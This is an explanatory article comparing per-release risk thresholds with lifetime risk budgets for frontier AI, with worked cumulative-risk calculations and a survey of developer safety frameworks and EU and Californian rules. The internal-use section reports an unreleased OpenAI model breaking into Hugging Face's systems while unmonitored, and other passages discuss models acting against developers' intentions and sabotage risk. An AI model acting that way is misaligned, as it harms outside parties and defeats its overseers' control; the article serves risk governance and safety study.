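# Per-release risk thresholds and lifetime risk budgets for frontier AI

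## Two ways to limit the risk from a series of AI models

Per-release risk thresholds and lifetime risk budgets are two rules for limiting the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. Both apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models. Under a per-release threshold, a developer may release a new model if that model's own risk is below a fixed level. A lifetime risk budget limits the total risk from developing a whole series of models, and each new model uses up part of the budget.

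AI developers currently judge their models one at a time, partly because of what they can measure. A lifetime risk budget for AI is only a proposal, and much about it is unsettled, including who would hold the budget and how large it should be. The reason for proposing one is that developers release many models, and a risk that looks acceptable for one release can add up over many releases to a total that nobody would have accepted at the outset.

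### What the rules limit

A release is a decision to put a model into use. An external release makes the model available outside the company that built it, to the public or to selected customers. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for example, had only strictly limited distribution from early April 2026, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article about the models that followed it. An internal release, or internal deployment, puts the model to work for the company's own staff, for instance writing code or running experiments. A model can do damage in either setting, so a limit on the risk of releases has to cover both.

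A percentage risk of catastrophe means little until "catastrophe" is defined. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, so a probability alone doesn't fully describe a risk. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large developers, describes catastrophic potential in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) as severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars, and acknowledges that developers share no standard figure. For comparison, it cites the UK's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. A 1% chance of such an event is very different from a 1% chance of human extinction. Calculations of the risk from a series of models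 treat the severity as fixed and track only the probability.

A per-release threshold limits the hazard of each release, which is the probability that the release causes the catastrophe, given that none has happened before. A lifetime budget limits the cumulative risk, which is the probability that at least one release in the series causes the catastrophe. A risk tolerance is the most risk that a decision-maker will accept, stated per release, per year or in total.

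No instrument can measure a model's hazard directly, so developers rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. An example would be enough knowledge of biology to help an unskilled person make a weapon. These thresholds stand in for a direct limit on risk. Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI consider capabilities easier to evaluate than risk. They suggest first deciding how much risk is tolerable, then using that decision to help set the capability thresholds.

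Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it warned that misuse of the model's cybersecurity abilities could cause serious damage without safeguards, so it passed queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The residual risk was the danger that remained despite this measure. Residual risk depends on the safeguards as much as on the model, so the same abilities can be released with different residual risks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two products as a single model with different levels of safeguards, one on general sale and the other for approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

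A model's absolute risk is the full risk it poses, including any harm that other models would cause anyway. Its marginal risk is the risk it adds to a stated baseline, such as a world without AI or a world that already contains rivals' models. Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that if its developer held it back, people using a rival's model would cause the same catastrophe with a probability of 0.4%. The absolute risk is 0.5%, and the marginal risk relative to a world with the rival's model is 0.1 percentage points. The hazards in the calculations that follow are absolute risks.

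### How many releases there are

Anthropic launched twelve models for general use between 5 February and 9 November 2026. Its *Release notes* list eleven: Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February), Sonnet 4.6 (17 February), Opus 4.7 (16 April), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 June), Sonnet 5 (30 June), Opus 5 (24 July), Fable 5.1 (1 September), Opus 5.5 (22 September), Sonnet 5.5 (28 September) and Haiku 5.5 (7 October). Its *Claude Platform release notes* add Fable 5.2 (9 November).

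OpenAI's pace was similar, with nine launch days from March to November, not counting updates to the chat model or models specialised in speech, images, coding, biology or security. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists GPT-5.4 on 5 March, two smaller versions of it on 17 March, GPT-5.5 on 24 April, the three GPT-5.6 models on 9 July, GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced the ninth launch, which took place on 17 November according to Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*.

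Both totals depend on what one counts. Including GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date to 5 February, would raise OpenAI's total from nine to ten. Excluding the cheaper Sonnet and Haiku lines, on the grounds that they were not quite at the frontier, would cut Anthropic's from twelve to eight. Anthropic also suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after launching it, and restored access on 1 July. Strictly speaking, this was a second decision to deploy the same model. Internal releases do not appear in public announcements.

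Old models also stay in service after new ones are released. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025 and scheduled its retirement from the company's API for 30 November 2026, so all twelve of the 2026 launches took place while it was in service. The hazard of a release has to cover that whole period, including the months when customers use the model alongside its successors.

Anthropic's twelve launches were about 25 days apart on average. A developer that kept up this pace would reach forty releases in under three years. Forty is therefore a reasonable number for a worked example, and may well be low for two or more developers combined.

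### Adding up the hazards

Number the releases from 1 to *n* and write *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on for their hazards. The first release passes without catastrophe with probability 1 − *h*₁. If it does, the second passes with probability 1 − *h*₂, so both pass with probability (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂). Each further release multiplies the chance of a clean record by one more factor of this kind. Cumulative risk, *R*, is whatever is left over:

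$$R_n = 1 - (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n)$$

The formula holds whether or not the releases are independent, because each hazard is already conditional on the earlier releases having been safe. But an assessor needs independence to keep using the same hazard for a later release no matter how the earlier ones turned out.

A second way of writing the formula gives the upper bound. A new release can cause the first catastrophe only if the series has been safe so far, so it adds its hazard multiplied by the probability of a safe record:

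$$R_n = R_{n-1} + (1-R_{n-1})\,h_n$$

The factor in brackets is never more than 1, so each release adds at most its own hazard to the cumulative risk. The cumulative risk therefore cannot exceed the sum of the hazards. When the cumulative risk is small, the factor stays close to 1 and the sum nearly equals the cumulative risk.

If forty independent releases each carry a 0.5% risk, the chance that all forty pass without incident is 0.995^40, or 81.8%, so the cumulative risk is 18.2%. Adding the forty risks gives 20%. A decision-maker who would accept a risk of 1 in 200 but refuse one of nearly 1 in 5 has a problem, because approving all forty releases means accepting the risk they would refuse.

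The 18.2% figure is the cumulative risk as assessed before the first release, and it assumes that every model carries the full 0.5% risk that the threshold allows. If the typical model carried a tenth of that risk, the cumulative risk over forty releases would be about 2%. 18.2% is therefore the most that the threshold permits across forty independent releases, and a careful developer may incur far less.

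The same calculation can start from a total and give the limit for each release. If forty releases carry equal hazards and the total must stay within 5%, each hazard can be no more than about 0.13%, roughly a quarter of the original 0.5% threshold. Dividing 5% by forty gives 0.125%, which is slightly stricter than necessary because simple addition ignores the overlap between the risks. A developer that stayed at 0.5% per release would have used 4.9% by the tenth model, and the eleventh would take the total to 5.4%. A budget need not be split equally, and there are several rules for dividing one.

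The difference between the two rules depends on how large the hazards are. Koessler and colleagues use a made-up example in which a company accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon with a model's help. At a hazard of 0.01%, forty independent releases carry a total risk of only 0.4%, and it would take more than five hundred to reach 5%. If hazards are really that low, a per-release threshold limits total risk almost as well as a budget, without anyone having to track the total, but at a hazard of 0.5% it does not.

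### When releases share a flaw

Independence is a strong assumption for models that one company releases a few weeks apart, because they may share training methods, safeguards and testers' blind spots. In a simple example, there is a 5% chance that a flaw common to the developer's whole approach gives every release a 10% hazard, and a 95% chance that there is no flaw and no hazard. Nobody knows beforehand which case is true.

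The first release carries a risk of 5% times 10%, or 0.5%, as before, so an assessor looking at that release alone could not tell the two cases apart. Over forty releases, however, their cumulative risks differ widely. If the flaw exists, the chance that all forty releases pass without catastrophe is 0.9 to the 40th power, or about 1.5%, so catastrophe is close to certain. If the flaw does not exist, catastrophe is impossible, so the cumulative risk is 5% of 98.5%, or about 4.9%. Further releases cannot raise it above 5%.

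The total is lower because a safe record is evidence. Ten safe releases in a row are certain if there is no flaw, and have a probability of only about 35% if there is one. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance of the flaw after ten safe releases is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9^{10}}{0.05 \times 0.9^{10} + 0.95} \approx 1.8\%$$

The hazard of the eleventh release is a tenth of that, about 0.18%. After forty safe releases, the hazard of the next one is below 0.01%. Putting these falling hazards into the product formula necessarily gives the same 4.9%.

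| Number of releases | Sum of 0.5% for each | Cumulative risk, independent releases | Cumulative risk, shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 5% | 4.9% | 3.3% |
| 40 | 20% | 18.2% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 50% | 39.4% | 5.0% |
| 200 | 100% | 63.3% | 5.0% |

A 0.5% risk at the first release does not determine the total risk of the series. Suppose an assessor puts the risk of each of forty releases at 0.5%, judging each one separately and without knowing how the others went. The total risk can be as low as 0.5%, if all of them would fail together or not at all, or as high as 20%, if no two could fail together. If the releases fail independently, the total is near the top of this range. Adding up the separate figures never understates the total if the figures are right, but with a shared flaw the sum is about four times too high.

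The risk also comes earlier when the models share a flaw, with about two thirds of the forty-release risk falling on the first ten releases. Work to find the flaw before the first release would remove most of the danger from the entire series. When the hazards are independent, work on the first model doesn't make the fortieth safer, so each release needs its own safety work.

A safe record is reassuring only if the flaw has been active all along. Suppose the flaw is harmless in weaker models and starts to matter only at the thirty-first release. Thirty safe releases are then just as likely with the flaw as without it, so the chance of the flaw is still 5% and the thirty-first release carries the full 0.5% risk. Each new frontier model is, almost by definition, more capable than the last, so a developer cannot simply assume that the danger posed by the next model was already present in earlier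 ones. A real series probably has some hazards that past experience has largely ruled out and others that arrive with new abilities.

### Series without an end

If each release carries the same positive hazard *h* and the number of releases is unlimited, a per-release threshold allows the cumulative risk to approach 100%. The chance that *n* releases all pass without incident is (1 − *h*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, however small *h* is. At a hazard of 0.5%, the cumulative risk passes 50% at the 139th release and 99% at the 919th. With a stricter threshold, it takes more releases to reach these levels, but the cumulative risk still reaches them.

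An endless series can stay under a cap only if the hazards shrink fast enough for their sum to converge to a finite number. Hazards that start at 2.5% and halve with each release add up to 5%, and the cumulative risk never exceeds 4.9%. The shared-flaw case is similar, since each safe release cuts the next hazard by about a tenth.

Reducing the hazard with each release does not necessarily limit the cumulative risk. If the hazard is 0.5% for the first release, half of that for the second, a third for the third and so on, the sum of the hazards grows without limit and the cumulative risk tends to certainty. If the hazard instead falls with the square of the release number (a quarter for the second, a ninth for the third), the sum never exceeds 0.83%. A finite sum guarantees only that the cumulative risk stays below certainty. To keep the risk within a particular cap, the sum must also be small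 enough, and a sum no larger than the cap always suffices.

This should not be taken too literally for AI, because nobody expects an infinite series of releases. With the hazards that fall as 1, ½, ⅓, it would take about 16,000 releases to reach a cumulative risk of 5%, so their eventual divergence has little practical importance. It matters more that a per-release threshold does not require hazards to fall. A developer can comply every time by keeping each model just under the limit, while the cumulative risk keeps rising.

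### Limits per release, per year and in total

Regulators in other industries often set risk limits per unit of activity or time. Koessler and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. They also report that in the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

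*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts the aviation figure into one catastrophic event per 114,155 plane-years, where a plane-year is one aircraft flying continuously for a year. The converted figure is still a rate, so it doesn't limit the total risk. At exactly that rate, an industry whose aircraft flew a hundred million hours in total would have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic event, and an industry that flew ten times as many hours would have one on average.

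For AI, Campos and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, prefer a tolerance stated per unit of time. Their example is a chance of at most 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They also treat the tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems, so the combined risk from all the models in use during a year would have to stay within it. This addresses a weakness of the per-release threshold, under which every launch gets a new allowance. However, an annual tolerance does not cap the risk accumulated over many years. If the risk were 10% every year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one such event would be 41% after five years and 65% after ten.

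Whether that is a defect depends on the kind of harm. Infrastructure can be damaged, repaired and damaged again, so it is natural to control the yearly rate of such events. An unrecoverable catastrophe can happen only once, and a constant yearly rate describes how fast the chance of avoiding it falls over time.

If a developer releases one model a month, each with a hazard of 0.13%, the risk is about 1.5% a year and 5% over the forty models it plans to release in three years and four months. As long as the developer keeps to this plan, setting the limit per release, per year or for the whole series has nearly the same effect. If it doubles its pace, the limit per release allows the yearly risk to rise to about 3%, while a limit of 1.5% a year would require it to halve the average hazard per release. If the programme instead runs for ten years, the yearly limit allows a cumulative risk of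 14%.

A cap of 5% on total risk stays the same however fast the developer releases models and however long the series lasts. To apply it, the developer needs to know which releases belong to the series, when the series begins and ends, and how much risk the earlier models have already used. The other two limits don't require this information. Suppose the developer has used its whole 5% on forty models and wants to release a forty-first, again with a hazard of 0.13%. The per-release limit allows it, and so does the yearly limit if the pace has not changed, but the cap rules out any further release with a hazard above zero.

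## Why safety frameworks judge one model at a time

No AI developer works under a lifetime risk budget. Existing limits are mostly in safety frameworks, the policies in which developers say how they will assess and control their models' most severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, found the same basic design in three early frameworks. The developer tests for dangerous abilities, typically during training and both before and after deployment, and halts development or deployment if its safeguards cannot manage the risk. European and Californian rules have since built on this design.

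### One decision for each model

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from May 2025 to February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep the risk at an acceptable level. The policy matched capability thresholds to required safeguards instead of giving a number for acceptable risk. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached this threshold needed protection against persistent attempts at misuse and against theft by non-state attackers.

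Staff first checked whether a model needed a full assessment. It did if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one, meaning that it had at least four times the effective compute or that six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute expresses a gain in performance as the amount of extra computing power that would have produced it. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, asked for it.

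Anthropic compared each new model with the last one it had assessed, not the last one released, so it could not avoid an assessment by scaling up in small steps. If each new model had 1.5 times the effective compute of its predecessor, the third would have 3.4 times the effective compute of the last assessed model, and the fourth, at 5.1 times, would need a full assessment. The policy in effect kept a running total of capability gains but not of risk. Once a model had passed, its risk did not reduce the amount allowed for the next one.

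In a full assessment, staff mapped the most likely ways for the model to cause serious harm and tested whether it had the abilities involved. They had to draw out those abilities with the kinds of resources a real attacker would have, and to test versions without safety training, because refusals could hide what a model could do. They also informally forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of testing. Staff reported the findings in a Capability Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the model was far enough below the thresholds. If staff could not show that it was, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed the threshold and would have to show in a Safeguards Report that the stronger protections were in place.

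The remedies for failure also applied mainly to individual models. Anthropic could block some of a model's answers, replace the model with a less capable one or, in an extreme case, delete the original model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If a model's security was inadequate, Anthropic would also pause the training of any model at least as capable.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, has a similar structure. It defines levels of capability that meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI tests its models for them during development and before deployment. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two reports, one on whether the model has crossed a threshold and one on the safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both, assesses the residual risk and advises OpenAI's leaders on whether the model is safe enough to deploy.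 OpenAI publishes the findings with each frontier release.

The release of GPT-6 Astra is an example of this process. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it did. Given suitable tools and access, and without step-by-step human direction, the model could find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them. Astra was the first model OpenAI had classified as Critical, and the classification required stronger safeguards. OpenAI launched it on 3 September. Crossing even the highest threshold therefore changed the conditions for releasing Astra, but it did not reduce the amount of risk allowed for later models.

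OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting its safety framework because the document, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company still used the existing thresholds to classify Astra two weeks later.

OpenAI (2026) also published a separate document for regulators, the Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May to explain how its practices meet Californian and European requirements. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. In the new document, OpenAI reports that it estimates the probability and severity of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from cyberattacks and from loss of control over AI. Its estimates for harmful manipulation were still at an early stage. This is a step beyond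 capability thresholds, because the product formula for cumulative risk requires estimated probabilities. A budget would also need a rule for combining the estimates from successive models and a limit on the result.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses critical capability levels, which serve the same purpose as Anthropic's thresholds. The company runs early-warning tests with an alert threshold that a model should reach before it reaches a critical level. When a model reaches the alert threshold, a governance body such as the company's AGI Safety Council reviews a response plan, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison on the forum LessWrong. Version 3 of the framework, from September 2025, also provides for a safety case review before the company externally launches a model that has reached a critical level.

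*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long written such arguments. AI developers who write a safety case can choose what kind of evidence to offer, which a fixed list of safeguards would not allow. The definition still concerns one system and one decision to deploy it.

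### The same unit in European and Californian rules

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that place the most capable general-purpose models on the European market. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed up to it. Under the Code, a developer defines tiers of risk in advance and decides whether the systemic risks from a model are acceptable. The tiers must refer to the model's capabilities, but estimates of risk are optional, so a developer can follow the Code without stating a probability.

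The developer has to leave a safety margin in this decision to allow for the limits of its tests and safeguards. The margin guards against mistakes about one model, but not against the risk that accumulates across many models. Suppose a developer would accept a 0.5% hazard per release, but leaves a margin by refusing anything above 0.25%. Over forty independent releases, the maximum cumulative risk falls from 18.2% to 9.5%. After another forty releases, the maximum is back to about 18%.

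Under the Code, developers normally send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before placing it on the market. They must update the report if they have reason to think that their original justification no longer holds. For their most capable models, they must also update it at least every six months, with some exceptions. These updates allow for changes in a model's risk while it is in service, for instance because users find new ways to apply it. But each update reassesses a single model, so a developer with six acceptable models does not have to show that their combined risk is acceptable.

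California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect at the start of 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. When they deploy a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing one, they must publish a report that includes a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. They must also review their assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company.

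SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving a frontier model. The law is much less precise about probability, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". Each developer chooses the thresholds in its own framework, and the state sets no maximum risk for a model, a year or a company.

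One of the law's duties goes beyond individual models. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. The state therefore gets regular information about internal use as a whole, but the provision does not let it stop that use when the total risk reaches a certain level.

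### Reasons for judging models separately

Anthropic has stated some of its reasons for this approach. In version 2.2 of its policy, it wrote that it wanted safeguards in proportion to risk, with the strictest measures for the most dangerous models and more flexibility for the rest. That requires telling the models apart. Anthropic also wrote that it could not anticipate which safeguards would suit models far beyond the current frontier, so it would measure capabilities regularly and adjust. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) likewise gives no detailed advance list of the tests that will show whether a model has crossed a threshold. One can infer that a developer in this position would find it hard to divide a fixed amount of risk among models that are several years away, but Anthropic was writing about tests and safeguards, not budgets.

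In version 3.4 of its safety framework, Anthropic notes that the overall catastrophic risk from AI depends on several developers. It therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it cannot commit to following alone. This suggests that a company may also write rules about its own releases because it can decide whether to release its own models but has no say over its rivals' models.

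This reason explains why there is no industry-wide cap much better than it explains why there is no company cap. Anthropic alone decides how many models it releases and how much risk it accepts with each. It could limit the cumulative risk of its own series without anyone else's agreement, although it might lose customers if competitors had no such limit.

The other likely reasons are inferences from how testing, law and companies work. A developer can forecast what its next model will be able to do, but it can't test that model for dangerous abilities or red-team it (deliberately attack it to find its weaknesses) until the model exists. Testing also takes time. The first version of Anthropic's policy called for an assessment every three months, and the company extended this to six in October 2024 because its teams were putting frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. Anthropic admitted that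 it had finished one round three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. Staff who were already struggling to assess the latest model properly had little capacity to estimate the risk of a whole series.

Product law is probably another reason. The phrase "placing on the market" in the AI Act comes from European product legislation, under which a manufacturer must show that a product meets the rules before selling it. This gives regulators a specific product to check, a company responsible for it and a time to check it. Cumulative risk builds up over years, so there is no comparable time to check it, and if several companies contribute to it, no single company is responsible.

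Rules about individual models also make it easier to assign blame. If a model helps someone carry out an attack, investigators can ask what its developer knew about that model and whether its safeguards met the required standard. It is harder to blame anyone for exceeding a total. In the example, the developer has used its whole 5% on forty models, and the forty-first is no more dangerous than the others. Releasing it would break the rule, but the forty earlier decisions would be just as much the cause.

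Finally, companies schedule much of their safety work around launches. OpenAI publishes its findings with new models, so its staff have to finish their reports by then. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches, left in 2026 and argued in *The Atlantic* that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson was criticizing the company's culture, not its handling of cumulative risk, but a team that is always preparing for the next launch has few occasions to consider the combined risk of the whole series.

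These reasons justify testing models separately, but they are weaker grounds for setting a separate risk limit for each one. A developer could assess each model as it does now, record the estimated hazard and compare the running total with a cap, much as a household checks the price of each purchase and still keeps to a monthly budget. The more serious obstacles to a cap are the quality of the estimates and the question of who would enforce it.

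### Anthropic's reports on many models

Anthropic changed its unit of assessment in February 2026. Previously, the ability to automate the work of an entry-level researcher was a capability threshold. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would need to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but it was finding a crossing increasingly hard to rule out with confidence, and its assessments were more subjective than it wanted.

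When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published its report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy introduced Risk Reports that cover many models at once.

Under version 3.4, in effect from 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every model in public use on a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers any internal model that Anthropic finds could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, either by acting against its developers' intentions in high-stakes settings or by automating research. At a minimum, this includes any model Anthropic uses internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

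Under the policy, these reports do not accompany each release. At Anthropic's 2026 pace of one launch about every 25 days, four to seven new models would appear between reports. Anthropic fills part of this gap with extra analyses of single models. It publishes one when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed in public, and within 30 days of identifying an internal model with significantly greater risks. Anthropic therefore still judges single models, but it now also reviews the whole range periodically. The policy calls for that review to include an analysis of each model, with similar ones grouped together.

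A Risk Report must give the residual risk for each threat in absolute terms, assess the overall risk, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic relies on a comparison with other developers' models, the report must also discuss marginal risk. It must describe any changes in Anthropic's safeguards since the last report and explain whether the company's decisions to use models internally during that period still appear reasonable.

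An invented example shows the advantage of assessing models together. Suppose ten models are in service, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next six months. Ten separate assessments would each put the risk at 0.1%, while a combined assessment would put it at about 1%. The combined assessment would also show the effect of keeping old models in service after their successors arrive, which is easy to miss when attention is on the latest launch.

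However, such a report adds up risk across models but not across time, which leaves the same gap as a yearly tolerance. If ten reports in a row over five years each found a risk of 1%, the cumulative risk would be 9.6%. When Anthropic retires a model, the next report leaves out the risk that model carried while in service, but a budget would still count it.

The policy also does not say how Anthropic must express the overall risk. Version 3.4 requires an assessment and a justification, but no probability or maximum, although Anthropic's public page about the policy describes Risk Reports as quantifying risk across all its deployed models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. If marginal risk plays a major role in the case for going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees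 the company, must also approve the report.

In one respect, the new policy is less like a cap than the old one. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to restrict deployment and further scaling if it could not show that its safeguards met the required standard. Version 3.4 mostly replaces this rule with a judgement about risks and benefits, and with promises to delay that depend partly on what competitors do, though Anthropic can still pause whenever it chooses. The assessment is broader, but an unfavourable result no longer leads as directly to a refusal. A lifetime budget would need an assessment as broad as the new policy's and a rule at least as firm as the old one's.

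### Internal use and training runs

Assessments just before a public launch miss whatever happens earlier. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI then required the monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models that reach a certain level of capability. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI also paused some training for about two weeks.

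The incident happened before any launch decision, so a record of external releases would not include it. If staff were not yet using the model, a record of internal deployments would not include it either. A budget limited to releases, even one that counts internal releases, would leave out the risk from training and testing.

Developers have begun to assess these earlier stages separately. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision extended its safety-case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced abilities in AI research. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided the company's safeguards into three stages. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). During internal deployment, it tests their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend) and monitors their behaviour closely. For external deployment, it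 adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale.

OpenAI is also developing safety cases for training itself. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that is hard to predict. At the time of publication, the company was still writing a framework to turn these practices into rules.

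*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's guidelines for AI training safety. The safety case must cover containment of the model, real-time monitoring and training that makes misbehaviour less likely. Another employee then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and assessing the risk independently, and the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run.

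Some of the guidelines apply after training starts. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a problem that could undermine the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI should be ready to pause all affected runs immediately. This last rule deals with a shared flaw better than separate launch decisions do, because OpenAI can respond to one discovery by pausing every run that depends on the same protection.

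A safety case of this kind still covers only one run. A senior leader can use the veto to object to anything, including the number of risky runs in a year, but the guidelines give no total to compare that number with.

Reviewing more stages should lower the risk at each of them, and it also shows how much total risk a fixed limit per decision can permit. Suppose a developer allows a 0.5% hazard at each of three stages, which are training, internal use and the period after public release. The total for one model is about 1.5%. Forty models involve 120 decisions, and if the hazards are independent, the cumulative risk can reach 45%. Applying the limit to public release alone gave 18.2%, but that figure omits the hazards from training and internal use, which exist whether or not the developer reviews those stages.

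### What a cap would add

The table shows what each of the main texts assesses, when, and which of its features comes closest to a limit on total risk.

| Text | What the developer assesses | When | Closest feature to a limit on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy version 2.2 (2025) | One model | When a model is notably more capable than the last one fully assessed | Running comparison of capability, not of risk |
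| Anthropic, policy version 3.4 (2026) | All public models and some internal ones | Every three to six months, with extra analyses of much more capable models | Overall risk assessment, with no maximum |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 (2025) | One model | During development and before deployment | Judgement of one model's residual risk |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | One model | Before deployment | Estimates of probability and severity |
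| OpenAI, training guidelines (2026) | One training run | Before starting or continuing the run | Veto for each senior reviewer |
| Google DeepMind, framework version 3 (2025) | One model | In repeated tests, and before launch if the model has reached a critical level | Safety-case review |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | One model | Before it goes on the market, then at least every six months for the most capable | Decision on whether one model's risks are acceptable |
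| California's SB 53 (2025) | One model, and internal use of all frontier models | At each deployment, and about every three months for internal use | Regular summaries of risk from internal use |

To turn any of these into a cap on cumulative risk, a developer or regulator would have to set a maximum and block any release that would push the running total above it. Some of the figures for that total could come from Anthropic's Risk Reports and others from OpenAI's probability estimates. Neither company yet has a rule that uses them this way.

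Anthropic's recommendations for the industry set out what it would take to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low through a period of rapid advances in AI capabilities". A lifetime budget has a similar aim. But the policy does not specify how low the risk should be or how long the period will last, so a developer could keep the risk low in every report and still be unable to say whether it had met the aim over the whole period.

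## Risk measured against rival and earlier models

A 0.5% threshold can be much looser if it applies to a model's marginal risk instead of its absolute risk. Developers often use marginal risk, and what the threshold limits then depends on the baseline they choose.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes marginal risk as generally easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about them. A tester who cannot say how likely a biological attack is may still be able to say that a new model would help an attacker no more than an old one. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI systems that replace an existing process. Often nobody knows how well the old process worked, because checking costs too much or the outcomes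 come too late, but it may still be possible to compare the AI system with it.

Koessler and colleagues also favour marginal risk for dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks. They say the increase should be measured in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But they find it unclear which baseline to use for many AI risks.

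### Three baselines

One baseline is a world without modern AI, which in practice often means the technology of 2023. Attackers in that world have textbooks and search engines but no recent models, so a new model's marginal risk includes everything that recent AI makes possible. A second baseline is the best models already available from anyone. Against that baseline, marginal risk includes only the danger the new model adds. The third is the developer's own previous model. The UK's AI Security Institute made this kind of comparison in 2024 when it tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against the earlier version.

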